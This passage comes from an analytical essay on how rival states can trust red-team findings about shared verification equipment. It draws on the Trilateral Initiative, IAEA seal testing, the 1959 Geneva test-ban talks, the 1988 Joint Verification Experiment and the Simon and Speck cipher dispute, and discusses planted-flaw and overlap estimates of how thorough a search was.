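The first two American prototypes developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host read error codes on a private display, through a one-way link to reassure the inspector that the host was not tampering. This would help with repairs, but the IAEA would then depend on the inspected state to explain why the box had failed.

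### Who would supply the equipment

The parties also had to settle who would provide the box. If the IAEA did, each state would have wanted to examine it, using undisclosed methods, before letting it near secret material. Cliff and colleagues report that this might have taken as long as 18 months. Mayhew adds that a state that rejected the equipment might not have told the IAEA why or returned it.

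In such an examination, each rival would have privately attacked the neutral party's equipment, rather than the neutral party attacking equipment for both rivals. The IAEA would have learned very little from it. A state could reject the equipment because it had found a real leak flaw or simply because it wanted to delay. A state that found a hiding flaw and hoped to use it would approve the equipment and say nothing. After an approval, the IAEA would also have had to make sure that nobody had altered the equipment while the state had it.

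The working group preferred that the states build several identical copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and put the rest under seal. This resembles the random choice in the six-step procedure that MacArthur and colleagues proposed a decade later, and both methods are limited by how good the examining laboratory is. If the IAEA did the work itself, it would need people who could find a switch that a weapons laboratory had hidden. If it sent the copy to a member state's laboratory, it would be relying on a national team again.

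Mayhew says the group eventually agreed that all three parties should design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together. But the IAEA had built none of it by then. American engineers had made both prototypes, and Russia was to make the AVNG with American money.

### Why nobody used the system

Shea mainly blames politics for the end of the project. By his account, Russia and the United States were very close to settling a model agreement for the inspections by November 2001. But President George W. Bush's administration had rejected the disarmament agenda that included the project, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In 2002 the two countries declared the work a success and ended it.

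Cliff and colleagues give further reasons. The Americans wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. They planned to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative on the IAEA's board asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. A separate American-Russian deal on plutonium in 2000 also drew attention away from the Trilateral Initiative. The IAEA was supposed to be an equal partner in the initiative, but according to Shea it first heard about the 2000 deal when negotiations on it were practically over.

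Accounts differ on how close the equipment was to being ready. The working group said in its final report that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. The IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told member states in September 2002 that the experts thought their solutions could allow the agency to check any form of fissile material, although the project had developed methods only for plutonium. Cliff and colleagues list authentication among the questions unanswered at the end, along with what inspectors should do if the box gave a wrong or unexpected result. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to lost political momentum and to unresolved questions about authentication and about what would make the removal of material irreversible.

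The later judgement seems safer. The working group was reviewing its own six years of work, and outsiders could not check the claim because the final report and its technical annexes were still confidential when Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2010. Authentication did not end the project, but a government that had gone ahead would have had to solve that problem. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have solved it with more time, which is possible, though nearly 200 meetings had not been enough.

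Funding was also unsettled, and the parties never agreed on an official cost for the inspections. One unofficial estimate was $10 million a year, about what the US Department of Energy was spending on its research with Russian laboratories in 1998. In 1999 the IAEA's director-general had set out five ways to pay for such work, from voluntary contributions to several versions of a charge on all members, and stressed that the income had to be reliable and predictable. Voluntary contributions are a poor way to fund a tester because a state that dislikes a finding can stop contributing.

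### Who attacks the IAEA's own seals

The IAEA has much more experience with equipment for civil nuclear sites, where the material is not secret and the agency usually brings its own instruments. MacArthur and colleagues call such a system "inspector-driven", in contrast to the host-driven kind that Los Alamos demonstrated in 2000. Seals are a large part of the work. Inspectors verified 27,900 of them in 2021, according to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*.

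The IAEA requires a satisfactory vulnerability assessment before it puts a new seal or instrument into use, but outsiders do at least some of these assessments. Sandia National Laboratories assessed one of the electronic seals in the late 1990s, and it has also developed seals for the IAEA. In its slides on safeguards, Sandia describes the requirement as "rigorous independent testing". The testing may well be independent of the team that designed the seal, but all of Sandia belongs to the American government's weapons complex.

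Having an American laboratory assess the IAEA's seals is less of a problem for civil safeguards. The United States wants the seals to hold in other countries, so the laboratory has good reason to look hard and report what it finds. That incentive would have changed under the Trilateral Initiative, in which the IAEA was to begin its inspections at a Russian store at Mayak and an American one at the Savannah River site. If Sandia, an American laboratory, had assessed the seals for Savannah River, it would have known the weaknesses of the seals on American plutonium, and the IAEA would have known only what Sandia chose to report.

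The IAEA's process also puts pressure on assessors to be lenient. Instruments take a long time to develop and member states invest heavily in them, so a bad assessment at the end can waste years of work. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), published by Pacific Northwest, another American government laboratory, describes a remedy that the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998. A team of assessors joins the designers as early as possible and looks for weaknesses while the design is still easy to change. The IAEA used this approach to obtain an improved adhesive label seal, the VOID-3. The paper acknowledges that the approach costs more and takes longer.

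This method addresses Johnston's complaint that developers call in attackers too late, but it breaks his rule that no one who helped develop a device should assess it. Assessors who have spent two years improving a seal have partly become its designers, with a designer's blind spots and motives. The IAEA could avoid this by using one team during the design and another for the final attack, which would cost even more.

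### What money, secrecy rules and staffing could fix

A rough calculation can help compare the damage each problem does. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 systems have a serious flaw. Suppose a neutral team would find 80% of those flaws if it could examine everything. If it can see only half of each system, and flaws are equally common in both halves, it finds 40%. If it also has half the skill, it finds 20%.

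| Neutral team | Flaws found and reported | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, sees everything | 80% | 17% |
| Strong, sees half | 40% | 38% |
| Half as skilled, sees everything | 40% | 38% |
| Half as skilled, sees half | 20% | 44% |
| Strong, sees everything, but the reader thinks there is a one in four chance that it hides all it finds | 60% | 29% |

The rival of a state with a strong laboratory also put the chance of a flaw at 38% if it thought the government withheld half of the laboratory's discoveries. A neutral team therefore has to find and report more than 40% of flaws to be the better source for that rival. A fairly serious doubt about the team's neutrality does less damage than losing access to half the system. The numbers are invented, but the shares multiply, so a team with little access gains little from excellent staff or a perfect reputation.

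With both kinds of testing, the rival can learn of more flaws. If the neutral team reports 40% of flaws, the national laboratory's government also reports 40%, and whether one reports a flaw is unrelated to whether the other does, the rival learns of about 64%. The chance that a flaw exists despite two clean reports is then 26%, the same as for the joint team in the earlier example.

Neutral testers could hire much of the skill they lack. People who can attack electronics and software work in many countries, and a few million dollars a year would pay for a good team. More money will not, however, produce a warhead expert who has never worked for a nuclear state. How the money is paid matters at least as much as the amount. The two governments could pay equal shares, several years in advance, into a fund that neither controls, so that neither could punish a bad report by cutting the budget.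 The Gujarat trial paid its auditors from a central pool for a similar reason, but rival states have no regulator above them and would have to agree to bind themselves.

Secrecy rules are harder to change, but the states can divide the work so that the rules do less harm. Each host can keep searching for leak flaws, since it has the strongest reason to find them and can use its own warheads. The neutral team can concentrate on hiding flaws, using the full design and spare copies that have never been near a weapon. Looking for a hidden switch means examining circuits and software, which requires no knowledge of a warhead. However, the neutral team could not judge whether a clever fake would pass, because making a good fake requires knowing what the real object looks like to the detectors.

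A laboratory in a third nuclear state, such as Britain, France or China, would avoid the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Article I ban on helping non-nuclear states acquire nuclear weapons. American and Russian secrecy laws would still apply, and one rival would probably see the laboratory as its opponent's ally. Article I would mostly not apply to equipment for checking an AI agreement, but the host would have other secrets to protect.

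Doubts about neutrality depend mostly on who the testers are, so each state could be allowed to reject members of the team. However, each would be tempted to reject the people it most feared, including the best attackers and anyone who had worked for the other side. The remaining team would be acceptable to both states but might find few flaws.

The IAEA could do better by choosing national laboratories that have a reason to want flaws repaired than by looking for neutral testers. Suppose it used one kind of seal at Savannah River and another at Mayak, and asked a Russian laboratory to attack the first and an American laboratory to attack the second. Neither government could use a flaw it found to cheat at home, because its own store would have the other kind of seal, and each would want the weakness in its rival's store repaired. A laboratory might still exaggerate a flaw to hold up the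 agreement, so the IAEA would need enough skill to repeat the attack itself, though repeating an attack from a written description is much easier than inventing one.

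## When rivals accept a finding and when they reject it

A rival can believe a report of a flaw much more easily than a report of no flaws, because its own laboratory can repeat the attack once it has been described. Suppose Russian engineers claim that a certain radio pulse makes the green-light box show green beside an empty container. American engineers can repeat the test on their own copy of the box. If the light turns green, they can accept the finding without trusting the Russians or their motives.

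A report of no flaws gives the rival nothing like this to try, so the rival has to judge the first team's skill and honesty instead. This is why the chance of a flaw in the earlier example depended so much on who had searched.

Repeating the reported attacks also limits the harm a dishonest accuser can do. Suppose a team that wants an agreement to fail examines 100 systems, 50 of them flawed. It reports real flaws in 40 systems and invents flaws in 15 sound ones. A rival that can only read the 55 reports should expect 27% of them to be false, but one that can repeat the attacks will see which 15 fail and can act on the other 40.

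But someone who finds an attack may be unable to show it without revealing secrets. Simmons could demonstrate his hidden channel with ordinary arithmetic. An engineer who fools the green-light box with a fake warhead can't prove it as easily, because the rival sees only a green light beside a closed container. The engineer would have to open the container to prove the warhead is fake, and a fake good enough to pass might reveal what a real warhead emits.

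Governments also hold back evidence to protect the way they got it. American officials did not publicly acknowledge their spy satellites until 1978, when President Carter admitted that the United States was photographing the Soviet Union from space. According to *Technology and politics*, a chapter on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Carter might have released photographs to win support for the SALT II arms treaty if the intelligence agencies had not resisted openness so strongly. When a government withholds the evidence for a finding, it can only ask others to trust it, much as it would with a clean report.

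### Geneva, 1959

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and both sent scientists to Geneva to work out how to detect cheating. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because their seismic waves look much like those of small earthquakes. In 1958 experts from both sides agreed that a network of monitoring stations could police a ban, although they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

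More American tests that October made the problem look worse. Barth, who worked from the verbatim records of the talks, writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that American seismologists now expected 25,000 earthquakes a year to be stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, up from the 10,000 that the experts had estimated in 1958. The network would have to rule out each of these earthquakes as a possible test. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then sent their experts to another technical meeting in November 1959.

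The Americans also brought a theory about how to hide a test. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal could be up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

The theory came from opponents of a test ban. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had developed it with colleagues at the suggestion of Edward Teller, who strongly favoured continued testing. Latter and Teller had also written a book arguing against a ban. But Hans Bethe, a physicist and outspoken supporter of arms control, presented the theory in Geneva with Latter and also argued that it was valid.

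Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, at first refused to discuss the theory. His colleague Konstantin Goubkin then argued that a big cavity would have almost no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that the cavity might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov asked why Latter had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" The Soviet side finally dismissed the theory as speculation.

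Part of the trouble was that the Soviet experts took the theory as an accusation. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that the Soviets asked why a nation that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways around it. Bethe later recalled that they seemed stunned, because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. A red team's findings can also sound like accusations unless both governments have asked for them.

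It is hard to know what the Soviet experts really believed. Richards and Zavales say that after several meetings the Soviets admitted that Latter's work was valid in theory, but argued that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Harold Brown, a physicist in the American delegation, gave a harsher account that December in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, addressed to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that the Soviets agreed in private that a large cavity would greatly weaken the signal, then denied it in the formal sessions. Brown was an interested witness, since the same telegram urged the United States to resume testing. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, but a private admission would not appear there.

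The two sides also disagreed about the new seismic data. The Soviets objected that the American seismographs were not the type the experts had specified in 1958, which Richards and Zavales think was probably irrelevant. The Soviets had a better objection to how the Americans averaged the readings. At certain distances from an explosion, a layer deep in the earth spreads the waves out and weakens them, so readings from stations there make the explosion look smaller. The Soviets wanted to leave those readings out of the averages, but the Americans insisted on using all the readings.

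This changed the estimated magnitude, a measure of seismic signal strength in which each extra point means waves ten times as large. The table compares the two delegations' estimates for a one-kiloton underground explosion with those from later formulas.

| Estimate | Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|
| American delegation, 1959 | 3.65 |
| Soviet delegation, 1959, from the same explosions | 4.2 |
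| Later formula for the Nevada test site, 1981 | 3.92 |
| Later formula for the main Soviet test site, 1992 | 4.45 |

The later value for Nevada, where the Americans had set off the explosions, is almost exactly halfway between the two claims. At the main Soviet site, which mattered most to Americans worried about Soviet cheating, the signal was stronger than even the Soviet delegation had claimed for Nevada. The comparison is rough because seismologists used several magnitude scales that did not quite match.

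The Americans were wrong in other ways too. Carl Romney, a government seismologist in the delegation, had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China together had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that no one could tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

The Americans were right, however, that a cavity could hide a test. The British had already presented results from small TNT explosions in cavities that seemed to support Latter's theory. In March 1960 the United States carried out Project Cowboy, a larger series of chemical explosions in cavities. The results generally confirmed the theory, although the cavities weakened the signal by less than a factor of 300.

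### A tester who wants the agreement to fail

Latter's bias was the opposite of the gentle designer's. He wanted the ban to fail, so he had a strong reason to search hard for a way to cheat, and he found a real one. A rival would be foolish to dismiss a finding just because it came from someone with that bias.

His motive was still a good reason to check his figures. A hostile tester can exaggerate how much a real flaw matters, or describe only the best case for the cheater. In March 1959 an American government panel under Lloyd Berkner had already estimated that a cavity would make an explosion look about ten times smaller. By that estimate, a 300-kiloton test would look like a 30-kiloton one, and the network would have a much better chance of detecting it.

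Brown also told the chairman how he hoped to use the results. He said the failure to agree gave the United States "the best opportunity we may ever have" to show the world that the proposed system could not control underground tests. He may have been right about the system, but a Soviet official who read the telegram would have thought it confirmed his suspicions.

SIPRI's *The politics of verification* describes a cruder version, in which a government demands verification that it expects the rival to refuse. Its example is a proposed ban on missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote that President Nixon told the delegation to raise on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed such a ban, though Nixon must have known that they would almost certainly refuse. The rival can't test this kind of objection because it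 doesn't describe an attack that the rival could try.

Testers are most believable when a finding goes against their own interests. Bethe wanted a test ban and told the Soviets about a way to evade it. If Latter had searched for months and concluded that nobody could hide a test, his report would have been more convincing than one from a supporter of the ban. But the Soviets gave Bethe's support for the evasion theory little weight. Barth concludes that every scientist at the 1959 talks took his own country's position on the technical questions, although the Americans disagreed about the ban itself.

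The Americans could be just as dismissive. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in an underground chamber in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported signals as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets had "not given any confirmatory details". According to Richards and Zavales, today's formulas give the two explosions about the same magnitude, so the Soviet report was probably true. It implied that tests on Soviet soil would be easier to detect than the Americans feared.

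### Measuring the same explosion

The two countries never agreed on a full ban in those years. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited them to 150 kilotons. The new problem of how to measure the size of an explosion on the other side's territory held up ratification for 16 years.

Distant monitoring stations had to convert magnitude into yield, using a formula based mainly on American explosions in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet sites doesn't, so the formula made Soviet tests look too big. The Americans had known this since the mid-1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

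*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the American government handled the error. In 1977 a scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction for Soviet tests, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests' size. As a result, legal Soviet tests near the 150-kiloton limit could look illegal. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. A study for Congress found that a few Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit even with the best correction, but by no more than random error would explain if all of them had been legal.

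The Soviet government strongly rejected the charge. It could not repeat the calculation because the constants in the American formula were secret. The Americans, in turn, could not calibrate their formula against explosions of known size at the Soviet sites. Under the treaty, the two sides were to exchange such data on ratification, but neither supplied any until June 1988.

President Reagan wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within about 30%, and the seismic method only to within a factor of two. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that seismic measurements would be about as accurate if seismologists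 could calibrate them properly.

CORRTEX needs a hole next to the bomb, so it can't detect a secret test and would be no use for policing a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this limitation as a virtue because it would slow progress towards such a ban. Van der Vink and Paine think the charges of cheating also served to slow that progress. They were not neutral either, since both worked for organisations that were installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

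The two governments broke the deadlock by measuring the same explosions. In 1987 they sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, and in May 1988 they signed an agreement on a Joint Verification Experiment. According to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they planned one test in Nevada and one at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with both sides measuring the yield at each site.

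The Nevada test, Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. The American cables measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. If that was correct, the American cables overestimated the yield by 11% to 16%, well within their claimed accuracy. TASS noted the irony that the Americans' preferred method showed them breaking the treaty, but neither government treated the test as a violation.

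The reaction might have been very different if only one side had measured the explosion. The United States would probably have added a 163-kiloton reading from a Soviet test in 1985 to its list of likely violations. At Kearsarge both sides had their own readings, and everyone accepted the difference as ordinary error.

The Semipalatinsk test followed in September, again with both sides measuring on site. The American government did not publish the Soviet yield, although Soviet officials said they had no objection. The American negotiator later said that the two sides had never agreed to release it. So the experiment convinced the people involved but gave outsiders little to check. Some independent evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal listed the yields of many earlier tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of them, and its readings matched the published yields to within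 30%. This supports the seismic method, though four explosions are a small sample.

The governments then finished new verification protocols for the threshold treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Both sides now accepted on-site measurement, and the Senate unanimously approved the two treaties in September 1990. The James Martin Center credits the experiment with making ratification possible. That is plausible, but relations were improving quickly anyway. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the long delay was due more to disagreements within the American government about whether to limit testing than to real doubts about measurement. If they are right, the experiment may have given the government a good reason to ratify once it had become more willing to.

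Avrorin, who took part, thought the most important result was that each side came to see the other as people much like themselves. That was valuable for later cooperation, but the evidence that the two sides' instruments worked came from their matching measurements, not from this change in attitude.

### Two ciphers that nobody had broken

The NSA faced a similar problem with Simon and Speck, two ciphers it had designed for small devices with little computing power. In 2014 the American delegation proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards that companies and governments use worldwide. Most delegates came from countries friendly to the United States, but they still had to decide whether to trust ciphers from a spy agency that might want to read their messages.

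ISO delegates had good reason to be suspicious of the NSA's designs. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, describe Dual EC, an earlier NSA random-number generator that ISO made a standard in 2005. It contained a back door, a hidden weakness that lets its designer break the encryption. Secret papers leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden later showed that the agency had sought money to put such weaknesses into commercial products. Schneier (2017), in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*, quotes an Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, who cited these papers and said, "I don't trust the designers."

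Delegates asked the NSA for a design rationale, a document in which designers explain their choices, list the attacks they tried and say why those attacks failed. The most important choice for Simon and Speck was the number of rounds. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and extra rounds make it slower but harder to break. The delegates wanted to know how the designers had decided how many rounds were enough.

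In June 2017, four years after it released the ciphers, the NSA published a document claiming that more than 25% of the rounds in every version were still unbroken after years of outside attacks. The critics found that the document mostly cited other people's analysis and did not describe the NSA's own. When they worked through the designers' figures, they got less than 28% for all but one version of Simon and no more than about 18% for any version of Speck. The designers replied that the critics had taken a deliberately cautious estimate too literally, and revised it.

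Delegates also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it now knew of others. The designers refused to answer. The trade publication Tech Monitor also mentions a complaint that the agency would not explain its choice of certain matrices inside Simon.

Menn (2017), in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, reported that the NSA had dropped all but the strongest versions of the ciphers after experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that it was promoting them because it knew how to break them. The last ballot on the proposal was still 14 to 8 in favor, but that fell short of the consensus that ISO requires. In April 2018, at a meeting in China, eight delegations voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

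Nobody had broken either cipher. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* cites more than 70 outside analyses to support the designs and states that the agency knows of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them. It adds that the NSA has certified the strongest versions for protecting American national security systems. An agency would be unlikely to certify a cipher for that purpose if it knew of a weakness that others might find, but it might if it thought only it could use the weakness. The ISO group said that its decision was "not a statement about the security or quality of the algorithms".

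This dispute was about a report that found no flaws. The delegates had the complete ciphers and could attack them as much as they liked, but they could not know whether the NSA had better attacks than the academics. They also gave up little by refusing, because the standard already included two other ciphers for small devices. Two states with only one candidate for a verification system would give up more by rejecting it.

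Part of ISO did accept the ciphers. In November 2018, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published standards for their use in radio tags, the small chips that companies and armies attach to goods to track them. Rivalry does not fully explain the votes. When ISO first asked for views, Russia supported the ciphers, while Norway and Germany, both American allies, objected.

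### Four points of comparison

For each case, the table shows whether the other side could repeat the test, whether it took part, who gained from the finding, and whether the finder could show the finding openly.

| Finding | Could the other side repeat the test? | Did it take part? | Who gained? | Could the finder show it openly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cavity can hide a test, 1959 | Not by the time of the meeting | No | Opponents of a ban | Yes | Soviets rejected it |
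| Soviet tests probably exceed 150 kilotons, 1981–90 | No: the formula was secret | No | Opponents of further limits | Only in part | Soviets rejected it |
| Yields at both test sites, 1988 | Yes: both sides measured | Yes | Both governments | To each other, but only partly to the public | Both accepted it |
| Simon and Speck are secure, 2014–18 | Outsiders could attack the ciphers but not check the NSA's own work | It commented on a finished design | The NSA | The ciphers, but not the full analysis | One ISO group declined, another part of ISO accepted |

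In 1959 Latter and Bethe openly presented the whole theory, and the Soviet experts could check every equation, but they still refused to endorse it. They objected, fairly, that nobody had yet tested it with a nuclear explosion. When the Americans tested the theory with chemical explosives a few months later, the Soviets could have done the same, since they were setting off large underground charges that month.

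Knowing who benefited from a claim would have been a poor guide to whether it was true. Opponents of test limits benefited from both the cavity theory, which was largely right, and the charges of Soviet cheating, which were probably wrong. The other side rejected both. A government that judges findings only by who benefits will reject true ones along with false ones, so it helps if the government can check a finding by repeating the work.

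Taking part in the measurements seems to have mattered most, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of already wanting to agree. The 1988 experiment was the only case in which both sides did the measuring, and the only one in which both governments accepted the result. It was also the only one in which both governments had already decided that they wanted to agree.

These cases are too few to prove a rule, and because they are the famous ones, they may leave out many findings that rivals quietly accepted. None of the cases involved a red team attacking equipment that two rivals would share. The disputes of 1959 and the 1980s were about how well one state could monitor another from a distance, and the delegates who judged Simon and Speck were choosing a product. The cavity theory comes closest to a red-team finding, because it described a way to cheat that the other side could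 have tried for itself.

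## Procedures that expose a weak search or a withheld flaw

A report of no flaws can fail because the red team searched weakly, because its government withheld a flaw, or because the rival doesn't believe a true result. Several procedures make these failures easier to notice, but most of the evidence about these procedures comes from software testing and airport security.

### Planted flaws

A referee can measure how well a team searches by planting flaws. If the referee hides 10 flaws in a copy of the green-light box and the team reports 7 of them, the team finds about 70% of flaws. If it also reports 14 flaws that the referee didn't plant, the box probably had about 20 real ones, since 14 is 70% of 20.

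Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the share of flaws a team finds. A team that finds seven could have a true rate from about 35% to 93%. But ten are enough to separate the strong team in the earlier example, which finds 80% of serious flaws, from the gentle one, which finds 20%. The strong team would find at least five of the ten 99% of the time, and the gentle team only 3% of the time. A reader who couldn't tell which team had written a clean report put the chance of a flaw at 33%, but could lower that to 18% if the team had also found at least five planted flaws.

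Planting flaws works only if they are as hard to find as real ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills. It also cites a 1984 objection by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

Many airports also test their screeners with software that adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88% of them. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to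 90%.

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, some because the threat seemed to pass through another object, others because it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats the software had placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats it had placed inside a bag. The researchers conclude that the 88% is probably higher than the share of real threats screeners would catch. They still think the scores are good for comparing screeners, because those who do well on false threats also do well on a separate certification test.

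The same caution applies to a red team. If a team finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, a reader who relies on the first figure will estimate a 17% chance of a flaw after a clean report, when the actual chance is 38%. The score on planted flaws may still show which of two laboratories searches better.

The referee can make planted flaws more realistic by reusing mistakes that people once made by accident. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, did this on a large scale. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, reports that teams had to build programs that find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that competed, the planted flaws were often historic ones that the organisers had put back.

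Even with a known list of flaws, the score depended on what the organisers counted. DARPA reported that the teams found 86% of the planted flaws in the 2025 final, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 54 out of 70, or 77%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing the same 54 by the contest's 63 challenges, a number given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but the share they found can't be calculated because nobody knows how many such flaws the software contained.

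For a treaty device, the referee could reuse errors from earlier prototypes, but there may be few, and the weapons laboratories may already know them.

Choosing a referee to plant the flaws is harder. If the team's own government plants them, it can pick easy ones or leak the list, as someone leaked the attack plans to the guards at Y-12. If the rival plants them, it can pick ones that are nearly impossible to find, and it has to reveal some of its own methods. Each state could plant half the flaws and report a separate score for its half. A large gap between the scores would give both states a reason to look for the cause. The referee should plant flaws in spare copies and destroy them afterwards, so that no planted flaw ends up beside a warhead.

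Planted flaws can also discourage withholding if the team can't tell them from real ones. Suppose a team finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 4 real ones, and its government orders it to drop 3 of the 12 it found. If it chooses at random, it will drop 2 planted flaws on average, and its score will fall from 80% to 60%. A government that recognises the referee's style in the planted flaws can avoid this penalty by withholding only real ones.

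Designers can test the methods for examining equipment in the same way. Brotz suggests making deliberately modified versions of a circuit and counting how many an inspection method catches and how often it passes faithful versions. One organisation would develop the equipment and another the inspection methods, with one running blind tests on the other's work. He offers this arrangement as a model for cooperation between countries.

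Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, ran a test of this kind on microchips. One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. According to a summary by Semiconductor Engineering, the other team tried to find every change by comparing electron-microscope images of the finished chips with the original design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that this team missed some changes on the chips with the smallest features. The misses show users roughly where the method begins to fail. The method does not protect against a flaw in the original layout, which Puschner and colleagues assume is sound.

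### Two teams and the overlap estimate

Two teams can measure each other without any planted flaws. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. When two teams attack the same equipment separately, the flaws that both find play the part of the marked fish:

total = first count × second count ÷ number in common

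Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That would put the total at about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams have found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 undiscovered.

Suppose the second team withholds 3 of the 4 flaws that only it found. It then reports 7 flaws, 6 of which the first team also found, and the estimate falls to 12 × 7 ÷ 6 = 14. The two lists together contain 13 different flaws, so only one seems to be missing. But 7 of the 20 flaws are actually missing, and the second team's government knows about 3 of them.

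The trick works only if the second team knows what the first team found. If it can't see the other list, it may withhold shared flaws as well. Suppose it withholds half of each kind, 3 shared and 2 unshared. It reports 5 flaws, 3 of them in common, and the estimate is still correct at 12 × 5 ÷ 3 = 20. The two lists together now contain only 14 different flaws, so 6 seem to be missing and both sides have reason to keep looking. The protection is only partial, because a state would want to keep secret the flaws that were hardest to find, and its rival is least likely to have found those.

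Shared training also pushes the estimate down. Suppose the system has 20 flaws, but both teams learned from the same textbooks and can recognise only 9 of them. Each team finds 6 of those 9, with 4 in common. The estimate is 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9, and the teams have found 8, so they seem to have missed one flaw when they have missed 12. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Teams that talk to each other find more flaws in common, which lowers the estimate too. Teams that specialise in different kinds of flaw find fewer in common, which makes the estimate too high.

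Briand and colleagues tested these methods on data from experiments in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals at a NASA centre inspected requirements documents that contained 15 to 29 known defects. They grouped the inspectors into every possible pair, trio and so on, and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

With two inspectors, three standard estimators typically underestimated the total number of flaws by 36% to 52%. The one that makes the same assumptions as the overlap formula was 45% too low, so it would estimate 11 flaws in a system that has 20. Another estimator was closer on average but sometimes gave wildly high totals. Briand and colleagues found no satisfactory estimator for fewer than four inspectors. Scaling up the estimates to correct for past errors often left them too high or still too low for individual documents.

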